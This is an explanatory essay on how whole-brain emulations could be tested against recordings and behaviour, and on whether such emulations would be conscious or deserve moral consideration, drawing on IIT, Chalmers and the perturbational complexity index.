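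The test has a statistical weakness, because a model passes if no difference is detected, and differences are hard to detect in small experiments. With three animals, there are three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if all three model distances are larger than all three animal distances, a rank-based test gives a two-sided p-value of $2/20 = 0.1$, so no model could fail this part of the test at the usual threshold of 0.05. Such tests also normally assume that the distances are independent, which these aren't, because they share animals.

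Feather and colleagues accept that the test can be too lenient but attribute this to the data. They recommend checking how the similarity between animals changes with more neurons, stimuli and repeats, and treating a pass as a reason to collect more demanding recordings. This is sensible, but it would be safer for researchers to state beforehand how large a difference is acceptable and pass a model only if the data show that its difference is smaller. A model tested in a small experiment would then usually fail.

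The result also depends on the measure $\mathcal{M}$, which the user chooses. Linear regression can give a perfect score to a model that mixes signals the brain keeps separate, so passing with it is weaker evidence of a match. Feather and colleagues advise using the strictest comparison that suits the question, and several measures instead of one, which they argue also makes it harder to optimise a model for a single score.

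A model can even be more similar to each brain than the brains are to each other. Suppose half the variance in each person's responses is shared by everyone and half is unique to that person. Two people's responses then correlate at 0.5, but a model that produces only the shared part correlates with each person at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Feather and colleagues compare this to the wisdom of the crowd. Such a model would fail their definition if it were read literally, because the distances from the model to the brains are systematically smaller than those between brains. They also describe a stricter test for models with a source of variability, such as random starting weights. This test requires different versions of the model to vary as much as different animals do.

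The NeuroAI Turing Test is designed so that another individual's brain would pass it. The test is therefore suitable for a generic emulation of a species but not for an emulation of one individual. Feather and colleagues aren't trying to build either. They say their field usually aims to find the biological details that matter for intelligent behaviour, not to emulate every detail.

### Matching one individual

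For an individual emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom require activity "more similar to the activity of the original brain than any other brain". This could mean that an emulation of person A must match A's recordings better than it matches anyone else's, or that it must match A's recordings better than anyone else's brain does. Neither condition is enough by itself. A crude model that correlates with A's recordings at 0.10 and with everyone else's at 0.05 meets the first. The average brain in the last example meets the second for everybody at once, because it correlates with each person at 0.71, while people correlate with each other at only 0.5.

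A workable test would start by recording person A and 99 other people in two sessions some weeks apart. Researchers build the model of A using only A's first session, then score it against all 100 second sessions. The model passes if its best match is A's second session and if it matches that session better than any other person's first session does. Guessing would pick the right person 1% of the time, so one success could be luck, and the team should repeat the test with models of other people. The match between A's own two sessions shows how well a model could reasonably be expected to do.

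At the resolution of functional MRI, the identification part of this test is easy. A person's functional connectivity, the table of correlations between activity in different brain regions, is stable enough that a program can usually identify them by finding the most similar table from another scan. *Spine-prints* (2026) describes a demonstration that reached up to 95% accuracy among 126 people at rest, where guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. *Functional connectome fingerprinting across the lifespan* found that people remain identifiable this way across adulthood, in a group of 483 aged 18 to 89. According to *Fingerprints of brain disease* (2024), researchers have also looked for such "brain fingerprints" in EEG and MEG.

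A person can be identified from a small fraction of the correlations in activity between their brain regions. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, used 3,333 scans of 835 people. They divided the cortex into 360 regions, which gives 64,620 correlations per scan, one for each pair of regions. They used half of the data to find the correlations that differ most between people and least between scans of the same person, then used those to identify the people in the other half. As few as 40 correlations were enough. No particular correlations were necessary, since 323 picked at random identified people with over 98% accuracy on average.

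Identification is easy because it needs little information. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one person out of the 8 billion alive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has about $10^{15}$ connections, so a model could reproduce 40 of A's correlations and get almost everything else about A wrong. Even random noise would be identified as A if it were adjusted to have A's correlations between regions.

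A harder test would use individuals who differ mainly in what they have learned. For example, researchers could train two genetically identical mice on different tasks, build a model of each, and check which task each model can perform. This is closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, because they also expect an individual emulation to keep most of the original's memories and skills. The test requires recordings and wiring maps detailed enough to show what learning changed, and functional MRI is too coarse for that.

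### Proposed validation suites

The roadmap's short chapter on validation is mostly about testing the process of building an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom compare neuroscience to the early days of programming, when people corrected errors as they happened to find them. Programmers later adopted systematic testing for large projects, and Sandberg and Bostrom want the same for large-scale neuroscience.

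One proposal is to build a "gold standard" model with as much detail as possible, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. This would show which details matter. Another is to test reconstruction methods on "phantom datasets", artificial tissue whose wiring is known exactly. A program called NETMORPH can grow simulated neurons with realistic branches, which researchers could cut into virtual slices and try to reconstruct. They could then find mistakes by comparing the reconstruction with the known wiring.

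Both ideas are useful, but neither compares a finished emulation with a brain. If the gold standard lacks an important mechanism, all the simplified versions lack it too, and they may still agree with each other perfectly. Like other surrogate data, phantom datasets may be easier to reconstruct than real tissue. The chapter also sets no threshold for a successful emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a set of tests for emulation, because no single test captures everything. The tests would cover forecasts of neural activity, behaviour in a simulated body, and responses to controlled perturbations. The researchers point to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that gave AI researchers a common test and sped up progress without settling what intelligence is. A partial precedent for the set of tests is Brain-Score, a platform that scores models, mainly of the visual system,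 on many neural and behavioural tests.

Tests of forecasting, response to silencing a cell, and behaviour would catch different errors. A model that only continues recent trends can forecast activity for a few seconds but fail when an experimenter silences a cell. A model with the right connections but badly set firing thresholds might correctly predict whether other cells become more or less active after the silencing, yet still forecast poorly. A controller trained to walk might do well only on behaviour. Each test should therefore have its own pass mark.

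Zanichelli and colleagues don't specify passing scores for an emulation, and existing tests aren't yet enough to set them all. The researchers describe ZAPBench as based on the idea that errors smaller than the brain's own noise are acceptable. But the lowest achievable error on ZAPBench is unknown, so a score can't show whether a model has reached the noise level.

### Behaviour or neural activity?

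Researchers disagree about whether they need to examine a model's internal workings to test it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an "embodied Turing test", proposed by Zador and colleagues (2023), which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of a real one, regardless of its internal workings. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or a simulated fly might have to dodge a threat in flight. This approach is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which internal details matter. It also tests what an animal's brain is for, including coping with new surroundings. But Zanichelli and colleagues consider it more of a concept than a finished benchmark.

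The case for neural criteria is that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Zanichelli and colleagues make this point about human models, for which recordings are so limited that researchers might be tempted to rely on behaviour alone.

Feather and colleagues want a model to match both neural activity and behaviour. A behavioural match is necessary because a model of a whole organism that behaves differently from the organism must have either the wrong internal activity or the wrong way of turning that activity into behaviour. It isn't sufficient, because the model may produce the same behaviour through a different internal process. They exempt models of a single brain area from the behavioural requirement, since such a model may represent the area well without producing any behaviour. They also note that superhuman ability counts against a model in the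 behavioural comparison, because it distinguishes the model from a human.

The best test depends partly on what the emulation is for. A model for testing drugs has to respond correctly when a drug blocks a channel, so perturbations are the most relevant test. A model meant to preserve a person has to keep that person's memories. Present-day brain scans can't read these in detail, but the person can describe them. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the original try to tell whether answers come from the person or the emulation.

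Such a test would need held-out memories, just as other tests need held-out recordings. Before the scan, the person could write down hundreds of facts about their past that appear in no diary or message, and give the list to someone outside the project. A language model trained on the person's writing could only guess at these facts. An emulation that recalled far more of them than guessing could explain would have retrieved information from the scanned brain. It might still store and recall that information differently from the brain, which only a comparison of internal activity could show.

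## Would a model that matches the recordings have a mind?

People could still disagree about whether an emulation feels anything, even if it recalled its original's memories and matched the original's internal activity. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a system as conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Consciousness in this sense is level 6b on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success.

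Electrodes and scanners measure voltages, magnetic fields and blood oxygen, not experience. A match with their recordings therefore implies experience only under a theory in which experience depends on the matched properties. According to computational functionalism, a popular theory, performing the right computations is enough. Even on that theory, the level of measurement matters. Many patterns of cell activity produce the same EEG, so a match at the scalp is weak evidence of which computations took place.

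### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known argument for functionalism about experience. He argues that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences, whatever it is made of. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input.

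Suppose a silicon copy of someone's brain would feel nothing. Surgeons could then replace the person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly what each neuron did. The person's behaviour would never change, but by the end their experience would be gone. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would take the person from rich experience to none, which would be unlike any known law of nature. If it faded, someone halfway through might see only faint pink at a basketball game while sincerely describing bright red uniforms. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person who reasons perfectly well could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that the experience would not fade.

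A second version supposes that the copy experiences something different, such as blue where the original person experiences red. As the brain is gradually replaced, there must then be a stage at which replacing a tenth of the system changes the colour by an amount large enough to notice. Surgeons could install that tenth as a backup circuit with a switch. Flipping the switch would turn the person's red into blue and back, yet the person would notice nothing, because the two circuits work identically. Chalmers considers this even less believable than the first version.

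He presents these as arguments about plausibility, not as proof. Running the experiment would not settle the question, since the person would report no change whichever theory was true. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion, because the dispute is about whether experience can change while behaviour stays the same.

The argument depends on a far closer match than any score described so far can establish. Each chip must respond as its neuron would to every possible input, including those that never occurred during a recording. Chalmers thinks copying individual neurons, and other cells if they play a role, would probably be enough. He extends the argument to a program on an ordinary computer by imagining that tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take over each other's jobs, until one person does all the work from written records. A computer works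 similarly, with a few processors updating the stored states of many neurons in turn.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) denies that the idea of a perfect functional copy in another material makes sense. A chip might respond a millisecond late or slightly change the synchrony of two processes. As surgeons replaced more neurons, such differences would accumulate, and behaviour and experience might change. Chalmers answers that neurons are noisy, so a chip only needs to stay within the range of responses the neuron could have given. Sandberg and Bostrom use a similar standard, that the error be smaller than the brain's own noise. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change with use, so small differences compound over time.

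That is a good reason to doubt that a copy would be perfect, but a weaker reason to expect experience to fade. Two runs of the same noisy brain would also diverge, and nobody thinks one of them would be unconscious as a result. The objection needs a systematic difference between the brain and the copy that matters to experience. Separately, Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation.

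### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and sets out the properties a physical system must have for its experience to have those features. Its measure, Φ, is how much a system's parts constrain one another in ways they could not if separated. A network in which signals run only forward has a Φ of zero, even if it behaves exactly like a person. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that the theory can explain why the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, contributes so little to experience. The theory also implies that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, which many people find hard to accept.

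On this theory, a conventional computer running a perfect emulation would experience almost nothing. Tononi and Koch calculate Φ for the physical machine rather than the brain it simulates. Each transistor interacts directly with only a few others, so they suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it ran. They compare this to simulating a star, which does not bend space-time around the computer.

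Two systems can do the same thing with different causal structures. Suppose units A and B are each 0 or 1 and swap values at every step. Each affects the other, so the pair has feedback. Now let C be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they agree, and let D equal A. Two other rules then produce the same sequence of states: C never changes, and D flips at each step if C is 1. C affects D, but D never affects C. A physical device built to follow the second pair's rules would meet Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition of an emulation, because relabelling its states turns its rule into the first pair's. But it has no feedback between its units, so according to IIT it does not form a whole as the first pair does. Chalmers would not have to treat the two pairs as equivalent either, since he requires a part-by-part match.

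*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) analysed simple systems of on-off units and a basic stored-program computer that simulated them exactly. Under integrated information theory (IIT), the computer did not share the simulated system's experience, regardless of what that system did. IIT does not rule out consciousness in silicon, however. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as a natural brain if its physical parts had a very similar causal structure.

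The comparison with a simulated star, which has no gravity, works only if consciousness is more like mass than like addition, since a simulated calculator really does add. Functionalists deny that consciousness is more like mass.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines gradual replacement happening to Tononi. Without his knowledge, tiny machines transfer the work of his neurons to an external computer. This "Twin Tononi" still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. When he learns what is inside his head, he must deny either his own consciousness or the theory. Shanahan then imagines offering people $10,000 to be tortured while running on the computer, after which the experimenters would erase the memory and restore the biological brain. An IIT supporter should accept, because the theory implies that the computer would feel nothing, but Shanahan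 doubts that anyone would.

People could be reluctant to accept this only because they doubt the theory. Shanahan's stronger point is that nobody checks their own Φ before claiming to be conscious. Tononi and his twin make the claim for equivalent functional reasons, so it is unclear why only one of them is entitled to make it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a reply to related arguments, which is that first-person experience confirms the report in healthy adults, while nothing confirms it in the substituted system. This reply is consistent, but it would not help someone find out whether they were Tononi or the twin.

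### Computing a wave and having one

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), Godfrey-Smith says he thinks experience depends on a combination of two kinds of brain activity. One is signalling from cell to cell, which a computer can reproduce fairly readily. The other is brain waves, which are slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms in which ions move back and forth across the membranes of many cells together. These rhythms and spikes affect each other, but he regards them as partly distinct.

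This view says that a brain and a computer do different things, whatever program the computer runs, whereas IIT says that two systems doing exactly the same things could differ in experience. A program can calculate an oscillation, but no corresponding movement of charge spreads through the machine. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system might have such rhythms if it had new hardware, with something like cell membranes in its signalling units.

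Some of Godfrey-Smith's evidence comes from work in which researchers showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one. After the researchers paired the smaller object with activation of a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and their 20 to 30 Hz rhythms locked to its flicker. Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that this is only an association. He gives more weight to work in which electrical stimulation of the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronous and improved people's memory. But better memory isn't necessarily a change in experience, and many neuroscientists consider the rhythms a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Block asks why flickering electric lights, which might disturb these rhythms, have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

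A functionalist can accept that rhythms matter. If the electric field around neurons affects when they fire, a faithful emulation has to reproduce that effect as one more causal role. Many current models calculate the EEG from the simulated currents but leave out the resulting field's effect on the neurons. Such a model could match a recorded wave perfectly even though the wave had no effect within the model.

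Other critics doubt that brains compute. The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) presents a debate between Luiz Pessoa, Xaq Pitkow and Luis Favela on whether the word "computation" should describe brain activity. Computers can simulate weather although storms don't compute, so a successful brain simulation would not show that brains compute. If computation is only a way of describing the brain, a computer running that description need not produce a mind as the brain does. This counts against computational functionalism more than against Chalmers's replacement argument, which requires only that the replacement parts play the same causal roles as neurons. Chalmers accepts that if silicon could not do what neurons do, a silicon copy with the right organisation would be impossible.

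### Measuring consciousness with a magnetic pulse

Doctors face a practical version of the problem with patients who can't speak or move after a brain injury. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) tests the brain directly. A magnetic coil on the head activates a patch of cortex, and EEG records the response for about 300 milliseconds. Researchers trace the averaged response to its sources in the brain and make a table of ones and zeros showing where and when activity differed significantly from normal. A compression method then counts the distinct patterns in the table. If the table has $L$ entries, a fraction $p$ of them ones, and the method finds $c$ patterns, then

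$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With 1,000 entries, half of them ones, 30 patterns give a PCI of 0.30 and 45 give 0.45. The index is high if the response spreads and different regions react differently, and low if the response stays local or most of the cortex reacts in the same way. Random activity would also be hard to compress, but averaging over many pulses and testing for significance remove most of it.

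To measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI), researchers stimulate several places in the brain and keep the highest value. In a benchmark group of 150 people who could later say whether they had been conscious, a threshold of 0.31 classified everyone correctly. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed data from 15 volunteers, each tested awake and under xenon, propofol or ketamine. All were unresponsive under the drugs, but those given ketamine later reported vivid dreams. PCI tracked experience better than responsiveness, separating the conditions with 100% accuracy by whether people reported experience but only 87% by whether they were under anaesthesia.

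The index can also give a different result from ordinary brain waves. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues, in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, studied minimally conscious patients, who show brief signs of awareness. Some had mostly slow waves in their EEG, but PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in all of them. Casarotto, Comanducci and Rosanova (2016) concluded that some patients diagnosed as vegetative may also be conscious, because their PCI values are high. These patients can't confirm that they are conscious, so the inference rests on how similar their brains are to the brains of people who can.

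### High scores in simulated brains

In *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025) reproduced the difference in a whole-brain model with 68 regions. They simulated sleep by making the excitability of excitatory neurons drop more after each spike, and anaesthesia mainly by changing how long synapses act. They then gave one frontal region a 50-millisecond pulse. Across 60 runs per condition, PCI was clearly higher in simulated wakefulness than in simulated sleep or anaesthesia.

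However, the model is wrong about ketamine. It scored low when simulating drugs that block NMDA receptors (a type of excitatory receptor), with the same settings that Sacha and colleagues used for ketamine elsewhere in the paper. But people under ketamine score high and dream. The mismatch is easy to miss because the paper's human comparison data cover midazolam, xenon and propofol, but not ketamine.

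Breyton and colleagues varied the strength of the long-range connections in an 84-region model. A pulse increased the complexity of the activity up to fivefold, but only near one intermediate strength. They measured complexity over ten seconds and divided it by its value in an identical run without the pulse, so the human threshold of 0.31 doesn't apply to their scores.

Each region in that model has two changing quantities, an average firing rate and an average voltage, or 168 in total. If a high score proved consciousness, this small set of equations would be conscious, and none of the theories above supports that conclusion. Chalmers's argument requires a model to reproduce the causal roles of individual neurons, which averages over regions don't do. Tononi and Koch regard even a simulated value of Φ as merely virtual, and Godfrey-Smith holds that the program only represents a response.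 PCI can be trusted in people because researchers validated it against people's own reports, but nobody has validated it for software. It is still a useful perturbation test, since a model of an awake brain that scored low would be missing something.

### How to treat an emulation

Researchers may have to decide how to treat emulations before anyone settles these disputes. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* reports a mainstream view among leading experts that there is a substantial chance of conscious AI in the near term. But it lists Godfrey-Smith, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth among those who think conscious AI is distant, if it is possible at all.

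Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Gizmodo reports that his practical suggestions include virtual painkillers and a good quality of life for virtual animals. Under the same principle, a human emulation would have a person's claims to consent and legal protection.

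The case for the principle is that wrongly ignoring suffering seems worse than taking unnecessary care. Schwitzgebel and Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* supports part of this case by arguing that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, being made of silicon would not in itself excuse mistreatment. But Godfrey-Smith and the supporters of IIT deny that a program on present-day hardware would have experience, the relevant psychological property. Godfrey-Smith sees more reason for caution about insects and other animals distantly related to us than about current computers, whatever program they run.

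Excessive caution can also cause harm, because virtual experiments could spare real animals. Suppose an emulated mouse has a 10% chance of being able to suffer as a real mouse does. Replacing one painful experiment on a real mouse with one virtual run would reduce the expected suffering by 90%. But if virtual runs were so cheap that researchers did 100 of them for each experiment they replaced, the expected suffering would be ten times that of the original experiment.

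The principle is also hard to apply to unfinished models. Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex has no body, and Eon's fly can't learn, so it is unclear how much of the original animal's moral standing either should have. For complete emulations, Cision's *Can software suffer* reports that Sandberg asks when it is acceptable to "kill" or "revive" one, and what status several copies running in parallel would have. The analogy with living animals can't answer these questions, because a mouse can't be paused, copied or restored from a saved file. The rules for treating mice therefore don't settle whether deleting one of two identical emulations is a killing.
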